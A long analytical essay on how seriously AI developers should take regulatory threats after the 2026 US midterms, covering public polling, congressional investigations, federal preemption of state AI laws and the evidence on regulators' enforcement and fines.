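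Both results measure which way people wanted policy to go. Respondents could ask for slower development or more rules without giving up anything else they wanted from a candidate, so neither figure by itself should have worried a developer much.

Rankings come closer to measuring salience, but the question's wording matters. In Chapman University's spring survey, AI harming the political process was Americans' third-greatest fear and AI hurting the economy their seventh, both above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But people do not necessarily vote on their fears. Few candidates campaign on the threat of another world war, which ranked second.

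In a June 2026 Bloomberg article, Birnbaum and Allison found that the details of technology regulation ranked lower as an election issue, though voters included AI in their wider worries about jobs and electricity bills. This makes it hard to measure how much AI matters to voters, because someone who names the cost of living as the top issue may be thinking partly of data centres.

The strength of public opposition also matters, because people with strong views are more likely to attend a planning meeting or change their vote. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near their home, and that 48% were strongly opposed.

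Voters concerned about AI also had no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Voters who trust neither party on AI have no clear way to express their concern about it by voting.

### The votes on data centres

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that voters passed more than 30 local ballot measures restricting data centres on 3 November. The next morning, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned new data-centre capacity in the United States.

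The total may exaggerate how widely voters imposed strict limits, because mild restrictions and outright bans each count as one measure. Companies can also build elsewhere if enough other communities still want them.

These votes are strong evidence that voters care about data centres, but weaker evidence that they care about other AI rules. People who oppose a data centre over its water use may have no view on requiring outside audits of AI models. A developer therefore has to judge public concern separately for each issue, and sometimes for each clause of a bill. Public concern may force Congress to pass an AI safety law, but few voters will follow how the law defines a covered model. The developer could lose the public argument over whether to have a law and still get much of what it wants in the definitions.

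### Did AI decide the election?

Some evidence suggests that AI mattered a great deal in the election. *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Democrats had spent more than $100 million on advertisements accusing Republicans of accommodating AI companies too much. A Hart Research exit poll publicised by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

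Hashim disagrees, and thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. CBS News (2026), analyzing its own exit polls, attributes the Democratic victory to frustration with the economy and disapproval of President Trump, and does not mention AI. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy.

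These findings conflict less than they seem to, because voters can call several issues major factors and can care about an issue without changing how they vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans opposed a new one nearby, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

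The Democrats' lead on data centres is also hard to interpret, because they led on almost every issue. Some voters may have preferred the Democrats' position on data centres because they had already decided to vote for the party. Six weeks before the election, the public trusted the two parties almost equally on AI. Overall, the evidence favours Hashim's view that AI changed few votes in national races.

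Legislators' perception of public concern should matter to a firm at least as much as the concern itself. Culpepper argues that voters influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. Some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and Lau and colleagues wrote that voters seemed to have given lawmakers a mandate to address it. If the winners believe that concern about AI helped elect them, they have a reason to pursue the issue even if they are wrong.

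### What the new majorities can and cannot do

From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few House races still undecided at the start of December. They will choose committee chairs, schedule hearings and decide which bills reach the floor. Senator Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. According to the National Law Review guide, she wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.

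The election also brought two sponsors of state AI bills to Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who sponsored the broad AI law that Colorado later repealed and replaced. Both have shown that they want such laws for their own sake, but new members usually have less influence than committee chairs.

The majorities are large, but passing a law over the president's objection would take many Republican votes. The table assumes that every member votes:

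| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The bill's supporters therefore need seven fewer Republican senators and about 31 fewer representatives if the president is willing to sign. Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates, but a bill he dislikes could still become law as part of spending or defence legislation, which he would find harder to veto.

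Democrats also disagree among themselves. The National Law Review guide describes proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a charter for AI companies like the one banks need, and disagreements over liability and taxation. Incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees, according to Semafor reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader. He never scheduled a floor vote on Klobuchar's platform bill in 2022.

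Hashim expects a strong AI safety law to pass in the first few months of 2027. He reasons that four Republican senators should be easy to find after such a defeat, that legislators now fear the AI industry's campaign groups less, and that Trump may reconsider advice that helped his party lose. The National Law Review guide is more cautious. It warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle and gives the best odds to measures both parties already support, such as children's online safety and limits on chip exports.

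Much of this disagreement is about Trump. Suppose a developer had given a strong safety bill a 10% chance of passing Congress and a 20% chance of his signature if it passed, or a 2% chance of enactment. If the election raised only the chance of passage, to 50%, the chance of enactment would be 10%. If it also doubled the chance of a signature, to 40%, the chance of enactment would be 20%. The change in party control is a good reason to revise the chance of passage, but there is much less evidence for revising the chance of a signature, mostly guesses about how Trump reacts to losing.

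### Investigations need fewer votes

Control of Congress changes the threat of investigation more than the threat of legislation. On election night Representative Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, issued a two-word statement, "Lawyer up." Arnold & Porter's *Lawyer Up* (2026) points out that divided government will constrain the Democrats' legislative agenda, but that they will have powerful tools for investigating.

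| | Investigation | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The chair alone in most House committees; in most Senate committees, the senior minority member or a committee vote | Both chambers, usually with 60 senators |
| President's role | None in issuing a subpoena | Signature or veto |
| Companies affected | Those a committee chooses | Usually a whole industry |
| Likely timing | Letters at once, subpoenas early in 2027 | Months or years |
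| Direct result | Documents and testimony | Legal duties |

National Law Review's *From 'Lawyer Up' to 'Subpoenas'* describes the rules on subpoenas, which the new Congress could change. Congress may not use a subpoena merely to punish somebody. It needs a legislative purpose, such as examining whether to write a law, but with one it can study the same facts as a criminal investigation. Committees also generally maintain that lawyer-client confidentiality does not bind them.

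*Democrats Win Big* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that a congressional committee may approach even an innocent company because it has relevant records, and may prefer private interviews with its executives to a public hearing. The records can later help prosecutors or people suing the company. But committees have trouble enforcing subpoenas, and Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts that most disputes will end in compromise.

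An investigation avoids some of the free-riding that weakens threats against a whole industry, because a company cannot leave others to answer its subpoena. But the company can sit through a hearing and change nothing, because the committee cannot impose a rule by itself. The threats of investigation and legislation reinforce each other when a hearing reveals something alarming, because the publicity raises public concern and may win a stalled bill more votes.

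Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, changed its conduct under this kind of pressure. In November both parties called for tighter export controls. Lau and colleagues report that before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress, the company looked for Democratic lobbyists and announced new compliance measures, such as requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. Republicans still controlled both chambers when the hearings were arranged. A possible export law and the coming change of control both pushed Nvidia in the same direction, so we cannot tell from this case how much the election added.

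### What law firms told their clients

A year before the vote, Washington Technology's *Three steps tech companies can take today to prepare* (2025) warned companies that a change in party control could bring intense scrutiny of AI and of their ties to the administration. WilmerHale's *What Companies Need to Know to Prepare for the Next Congress* (2026) explained in October that committees investigate to fill what they see as gaps in enforcement. Companies may therefore face more questions from Congress when an agency enforces less.

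After the election, most of the advice concerned investigations. WilmerHale's *After the Election* (2026) told companies to use the weeks before January to review their past dealings with government, and warned that several committees might pursue the same issue at once. The National Law Review guide recommended an inventory of AI safety and security incidents. House Democrats had already asked five frontier developers to report such incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

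In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale expected a surge of federal and state bills and advised companies to estimate compliance costs while the bills are still advancing. Companies could save money by building one programme around the elements that many proposals share, such as risk assessments and incident reporting. Such early preparation makes sense when some rule is likely but its text is uncertain.

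The same alert told companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any they made matched what they told Congress and regulators. Investigators can compare a published safety promise with a company's internal records. The threat of investigation may therefore discourage self-regulation, even though the threat of legislation encourages it. The promises companies still make may be more reliable, since Short and Toffel found that facilities under close surveillance were more likely to keep theirs.

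Law firms profit when clients are worried, so these alerts are better evidence of what companies heard than of how large the risk was. The alerts also don't show what companies did. Still, their emphasis suggests that the firms didn't expect a comprehensive federal law within months, since they would presumably have put more of their advice into complying with one.

### Do investors react to a change of control?

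CBS News reported a sharp fall in the stock market as voters rejected data centres. Investors may have been reacting to local restrictions, the prospect of higher taxes on AI companies, or the Democrats' wider economic plans. Because the report covers the whole market, we cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the threat of AI regulation.

Elections are difficult to study through share prices because prices respond only to the part of the result that investors did not expect. Suppose a Democratic Congress makes a rule 20 percentage points more likely, and the rule would cost a company 10% of its value. The full effect of a Democratic Congress is then 2% of the company's value. If investors already put the chance of a Democratic Congress at 75%, a Democratic win should lower the shares by only a quarter of the full effect, or 0.5%, which ordinary daily movements could easily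 hide.

The best comparison is Shen's finding that AI-focused companies' shares did not react differently to the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020. But the public paid far less attention to AI then, and winning control of Congress is different from winning the presidency. The Democrats' 2026 win would make a better test because its size surprised almost everyone, especially if researchers compared companies that a frontier safety law would cover with similar companies it would not cover.

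### The states

Party control can change the odds of legislation more in a state than in Washington. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. A party that holds the governorship and both legislative chambers does not face Trump's veto, and most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate filibuster.

Democrats also won the office of attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. WilmerHale expected quick action from the 11 new attorneys general who take office in January. Eli Savit of Michigan promised rules on the misuse of AI within 100 days, and Nathan Johnson of Texas promised a 30-day audit of existing laws for gaps that AI had opened. Much of this is a threat to enforce existing laws, so a company has reason to check whether its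 present conduct is legal.

Party is an imperfect guide to how a state will treat AI. More than 50 of the 59 Illinois state senators voted in May for a safety bill with third-party audits, a total that required Republican votes. In California, a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it.

Newsom has since become more supportive of regulating AI. In November 2026 he published a long report calling for strong oversight of AI, and he later said he was willing to call a special session to pass safeguards. Walters links the shift to the public backlash and to Newsom's likely run for president. His 2024 veto is therefore probably a poor guide to what he would sign now.

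His successor, Xavier Becerra, will face a different pressure. California's income-tax revenue has run well above projections, largely because of the AI boom, and Becerra needs that to continue to balance the budget. The legislature's budget analyst, Gabe Petek, has warned of severe shortfalls if the boom ends. Culpepper calls this structural power, meaning that companies can influence a government without lobbying because it depends on their industry's success. Bavarian bankers and carmakers in Hungary found that such power varies by sector. The government there punished foreign banks with heavy taxes but kept courting carmakers. California could likewise restrict unpopular data centres and still go easy on the AI developers whose employees pay so much of its income tax.

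## Can federal preemption remove the threat from the states?

State legislatures can pass AI laws that Congress will not, but Congress can then override them. A company that expects federal preemption soon has less reason to prepare for a state law, even one the governor has signed. President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried repeatedly since 2025 to override state AI laws. Congress had not passed a preemption measure by early December 2026, but each attempt gave companies information about how long state rules were likely to last.

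### What a lower chance of preemption does to the estimate

Suppose a state is considering a bill that would cost a developer $100 million. The developer gives the bill a 50% chance of enactment. If Congress leaves the law alone, the developer sees a 60% chance that it will survive in court and that the state will enforce it. The table shows what happens when the chance of preemption falls from 50% to 10%:

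| | 50% chance of preemption | 10% chance of preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pending bill leads to a binding rule | 15% | 27% |
| The same chance once the state has enacted the bill | 30% | 54% |
| Expected cost of the enacted law | $30 million | $54 million |
| Value of a voluntary measure that halves the chance of enactment | $7.5 million | $13.5 million |

The chance of a binding rule nearly doubles even though nothing has changed in the state itself. If the voluntary measure costs $10 million, it is worth taking only when preemption is unlikely.

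These figures apply only if Congress acts before the law costs the developer anything. But a state law binds until Congress overrides it. If Congress acts two years after the law takes effect, the developer will already have paid for much of its compliance. The prospect of preemption therefore discourages preparation for distant rules more than preparation for rules that take effect next month.

The figures also assume that Congress puts nothing in the state law's place, but what replaces the law can matter as much as whether Congress acts. Suppose Congress would impose a federal rule that costs the developer $80 million and is as likely to bind as the state law. With a 50% chance of preemption, the developer's expected cost is then $54 million, the same as with a 10% chance of preemption and no federal rule.

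### The moratorium and the defence bill

The first attempt at preemption offered almost nothing in exchange. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget reconciliation bill, which senators cannot filibuster. Senate rules generally bar provisions without a budgetary purpose from such bills, so the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that June. A state could then have kept its AI laws by giving up the money.

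On 1 July Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it 99–1. Nearly all the moratorium's supporters must have voted with the majority once it was clear they would lose, so the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption in principle.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the moratorium, later called it a "messaging amendment" that he had never expected to get out of committee. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*, he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. A politician risks little by saying this about a proposal that has already failed. But if he was right, a company that took the House vote as a sign of imminent preemption overestimated the risk to state laws.

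State legislators kept advancing AI bills without waiting to see whether federal preemption would succeed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was still considering the moratorium. The following month, Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to cover frontier AI developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Republicans tried again that November with the annual defence bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Trump urged them to add preemption to it or pass a separate bill, and that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, was considering it. This attempt also failed, and it was probably the more informative defeat because the president publicly supported preemption and Congress could not easily drop the defence bill.

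In Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, said the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing." Amy Bos of the industry group NetChoice thought the idea that states would lose all authority over AI had confused Congress. If either was right, the next proposal would probably have to be narrower or offer more.

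### What the executive order could do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order does not itself void any state law. Congress can void state laws, courts can strike down those they find unconstitutional, and federal agencies can sometimes override them using powers granted by Congress. The order therefore told federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing powers that might override their laws.

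Agencies carried out these instructions unevenly. The Justice Department set up its task force through a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, but several other steps had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

| Instruction in the order | Progress |
|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | Created in January 2026 |
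| List "onerous" state laws within 90 days | Still missing in May |
| Deny some broadband money to the listed states | Depends on the list |
| Consider a national disclosure standard at the Federal Communications Commission | Stalled in May; attorneys general from 22 states objected |
| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement in July |
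| Recommend a law to Congress | The White House published a framework in March |

The order had its clearest test in Colorado, where a law due to take effect on 30 June 2026 would require reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April, arguing among other things that the law would force it to change what its Grok model says, in violation of the First Amendment. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case with its own claim that the law required discrimination, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains.

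Colorado replaced the law in May with a milder one based on notice, before any court had ruled. A legal threat against a state can work much like a regulatory threat against a firm, though we can't tell whether Colorado would have softened the law anyway. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed its statement on state AI laws, which used Colorado's original law as an example even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the commission had no authority to override state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

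The administration also pressured legislators directly. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back. The episode suggests that pressure from Washington can stop a bill but may not hurt its sponsor politically.

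In August the Justice Department backed another xAI lawsuit, against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). By November its priorities may have been shifting. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a second group that will coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

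The order raised the chance that a particular state law would fail in court or that the state would weaken it, but it did much less to raise the chance that state laws in general would disappear. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, promised to fight any attempt to withdraw his state's funds and told MS NOW that the president had no independent authority to punish states for their laws (*Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*).

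### Congress offers more and overrides less

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for legislation. It proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not penalise developers when someone else uses a model unlawfully. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, as well as control over where companies build data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

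House Republican leaders immediately endorsed the framework, but WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that a law would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Republicans hoped to win those votes by attaching preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

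A more serious bargain came on 4 June, when three Republicans and three Democrats released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had negotiated it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The table compares it with the earlier proposals and with its successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925):

| Proposal | State rules it would override | Federal rules in exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most rules aimed specifically at AI, for ten years | Almost none |
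| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, among others | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Published safety plans, audits every six months, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on frontier developers' risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus a power to halt models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk |
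| FRONTIER Act as rewritten, November 2026 | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Similar duties, with wider incident reporting |

The June draft left much uncertainty about which state laws would survive. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that courts would probably look at what a law does rather than how its drafters describe it. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might fall if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Saxena reported that Trahan's office acknowledged the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

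The draft met opposition from members of both parties and from state lawmakers. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

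Trahan and Obernolte collected comments for seven weeks, then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the bill's preemption clause was aimed at frontier safety laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States could still protect minors and regulate how companies use AI. These limits won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the June draft (Capitol Releases).

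After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan released a new outline that made the bill a federal minimum. Stronger state laws would stand, and the federal rules would apply where a state had a weaker law or none. Obernolte has not agreed to it, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. By early December, none of the three leading federal bills on frontier AI would have overridden stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

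A federal floor would create some uncertainty for developers. A state law might demand stricter audits than the federal one but allow more time to report incidents, and someone would have to decide whether the state law was "more protective." A developer that already follows the strictest state law would gain little from a floor, except that its competitors elsewhere would have to meet the federal minimum.

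Federal preemption is still possible. Any bill needs Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and probably Trump's signature. He and many of his allies have wanted preemption more than anything else from AI legislation, so Democrats may have to offer some of it to get a safety law. A developer could reasonably think that broad preemption had become very unlikely, but that Democrats might still trade away state rules on audits and incident reports. It would then see a state audit requirement as a less credible threat than a state law on chatbots for children.

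### Should there be one national standard?

Industry's case for a single standard is most convincing where state laws conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while restrictions on personal data limit what the companies may collect or keep to do so. A company cannot solve this by following the strictest law everywhere. Schruers added that differing rules are especially costly for small businesses, which may withdraw services from some states.

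His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the association made its own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be (Broadband Breakfast). The figure is therefore weak evidence of what companies spend on complying with different state laws.

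Frontier developers have had less reason to complain of conflicting rules. The transparency requirements in New York and Illinois are substantially identical to those in SB 53, according to Bullock, so much of the same paperwork can serve all three states. Their complaint would be stronger if the states diverged. Illinois has already added audits, and other states could define covered models or reportable incidents differently.

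Critics reply that preemption would remove the only rules firms are likely to face. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that the June draft left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. This objection was strong against the moratorium, which would have replaced state rules with almost nothing, but it is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because Congress could override the state laws only by enacting comparable federal duties in the same bill.

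Bullock thought the June draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good because it would block stronger laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so Congress might be slow to improve the federal rules if they proved inadequate. As Fiefia put it, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Bullock would accept a narrower deal in which Congress overrode state rules only on subjects it regulated itself.

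Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Companies would then have something close to a common standard, set at the level of the strictest state. The disagreement over preemption is therefore partly about cost and partly about who should be able to raise the standard later.

Even broad preemption would leave developers exposed to general state laws, such as the consumer-protection statutes that eight states used to sue OpenAI. The states alleged that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety tests. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) treats these suits as a sign that attorneys general are now willing to act quickly against AI developers. The moratorium, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act all exempted generally applicable laws, so none of them would have blocked such a suit.

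### Did state laws push companies towards a federal bargain?

Companies' efforts to win preemption may show that they took state laws seriously. A company that expected those laws to be weak or short-lived would have little reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for overriding them. In May 2026, policy analysts said large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a federal standard as state laws multiplied. One of them, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, warned that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)).

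The terms industry would accept for preemption are better evidence of how seriously it takes the threat of state regulation than its lobbying is. Companies gave up little by asking for the moratorium, because it would have imposed no federal duties on them. But two large trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, which included audits and heavy fines. Many of their members are not frontier developers, however, and would have gained from preemption without bearing those duties.

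Frontier developers had other reasons to want a federal law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could have restricted a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own emergency procedure, which included a hearing and court review. A developer might have supported the bill mainly for this protection.

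The timing of the June draft suggests that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, announced that April, also helped produce it. State laws gave Republicans and industry something to bargain for, and some of the draft's text comes from those laws almost word for word. But the draft needed a Democrat, and Trahan said she joined Obernolte because of Mythos's hacking abilities.

### Did companies stop preparing for state laws?

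There is little direct evidence on whether companies delayed compliance work because they expected preemption. Lawyers advised them not to delay. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explained that creating the task force did not by itself change companies' obligations. In May 2026 National Law Review said that the White House framework indicated where policy was heading but gave companies no relief, and that they still faced pressure to comply with state laws.

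At least some developers complied with SB 53, which took effect three weeks after Trump signed his order. Anthropic had endorsed the law, so its compliance is weak evidence that the state's threat survived the order. xAI's compliance is better evidence, because the company has been willing to fight states in court. It published a safety framework as the law required, though Bullock calls the framework barebones and cursory. The prospect of preemption may have discouraged xAI from doing more, but xAI may also have done the minimum because the law lets any developer comply with a vague document.

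Colorado replaced its original law less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect, so a company that had waited to build the required risk-management programme would have been better off than one that had already built it. Other companies may have learned from this to delay spending to comply with contested state laws, even if they no longer expect Congress to void them.

Industry's behaviour elsewhere suggests that it did not count on Congress to preempt state laws. In May 2026 Schruers' association asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and he signed it anyway. An association confident that preemption was imminent would have had little reason to fight the bill. However, the request doesn't show that member companies were preparing for the law, because lobbying costs far less than compliance.

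## Does the regulator have the powers, staff and record to act?

A state law that survives Congress and the courts still needs somebody to enforce it. The earlier example, in which a bill had a 15% chance of becoming a binding rule, included a 50% chance that the regulator would enforce it. If the regulator has few staff and has never brought a case, a firm might put the chance of enforcement at 10%, which would lower the chance of a binding rule to 3%.

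Low penalties weaken a threat in much the same way. Suppose an audit requirement would cost a developer $10 million a year, and the state fines developers $1 million a year for ignoring it but collects only half the time. Leaving aside lawsuits and bad publicity, the developer saves an average of $9.5 million a year by breaking the rule. It also has little reason to spend money trying to block the rule.

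A firm can judge an agency's capacity by its legal powers, staff, money and technical skill. The firm must also judge whether the agency will use them, and past cases are usually the best evidence of that.

### The enforcement pyramid

Regulators seldom start with their most severe sanction. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade the firm to follow it. Warning letters and civil penalties come next, and criminal penalties or the loss of a licence are at the top. The regulator moves up when a firm resists and back down when it cooperates, so most cases should end near the bottom.

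Persuasion works in this theory because the firm knows that severe sanctions could follow. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020) explains that mild measures are likely to secure compliance only while the regulator is able and willing to use severe ones. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls regulators of this kind "Benign Big Guns" and stresses that they also need a range of lesser sanctions. If a regulator's only sanction is to close a company down, the company knows that the regulator will hesitate to use it over a late report.

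A regulator that reliably returns to milder treatment when a firm cooperates also gives the firm the promise that Myerson thinks every threat needs.

### What one fine did to other paper mills

A fine can influence companies that were not fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, using data from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could identify violations even without an inspection. For each fine, they compared the violation rates their model predicted for the state with and without the fine.

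An additional fine cut violations statewide by about two-thirds in the following year. In an average month, slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation, so that cut would leave about 0.7%. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that had been fined, so nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation. The reputation effect alone reduced violations by 64% in the first year and 27% in the second, so a regulator that stops issuing fines soon loses much of the benefit.

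A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only about 0.11%, so whether the regulator fined anybody seems to have mattered more than the size of the fine. Regulators may have issued fines when violations were unusually high, so some of the fall in violations after a fine would have happened anyway. But Shimshack and Ward controlled for many differences between mills and years, and the effect of issuing a fine is large.

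Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on compliance, which seems to count against the pyramid because they belong to its middle layers. The result may still fit the theory, which predicts that such orders will fail without recent fines to back them up. Of the 23 regulators in the study, 18 issued such orders but only eight issued fines for these pollutants, so at least ten were issuing orders without a recent fine behind them.

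There are few frontier developers and they follow one another closely, so a fine on one might influence the others at least as much as a fine on one paper mill influenced its neighbours. But the mills had numerical discharge limits and could see what a fined neighbour had done wrong. A developer learns much less from a rival's fine if it cannot tell which conduct led to it.

### Do large fines change large companies?

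In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating a 2012 privacy order. The penalty was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and far larger than any earlier privacy penalty. Yet when newspapers reported the settlement on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose nearly 2%, adding about $10 billion to the company's value.

Share prices respond mainly to surprises, and Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The new information in July was mostly good for the company, because the inquiry was ending and the reported terms placed no strict limits on how Facebook could collect and share data. The rise in its share price therefore did not prove critics' claim that the penalty was too small.

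The settlement required an independent privacy assessor and regular certifications from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because it did not change the company's business model. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook's parent company, Meta, of failing to comply fully with this order as well. The case showed that the FTC could make a company pay a very large sum, but it was much weaker evidence that the FTC could change how a company behaves.

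European regulators can set fines as a share of worldwide revenue. The limit is 4% under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and 10% for a first offence under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts the largest platforms. Several of the best-known fines fell far below these limits:

| Company, law and year | Fine | Approximate share of annual revenue | Time taken |
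|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, GDPR, 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | About three years from the complaint |
| Meta, GDPR, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | Nearly three years from the start of the inquiry |
| Apple, DMA, 2025 | €500 million | 0.15% | 13 months from the start of the investigation |
| Meta, DMA, 2025 | €200 million | 0.14% | 13 months from the start of the investigation |

The delay in Meta's GDPR case was longer than the table suggests, because the dispute began with a complaint in 2013. Under the GDPR, the country where a company has its main European office usually leads the case, so Ireland's regulator leads cases against several of the largest American companies. It did not want to fine Meta over these data transfers, and did so only after the board that represents all the EU's data-protection regulators instructed it to. A company can therefore face severe penalties under the law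 and still expect its lead regulator to be lenient.

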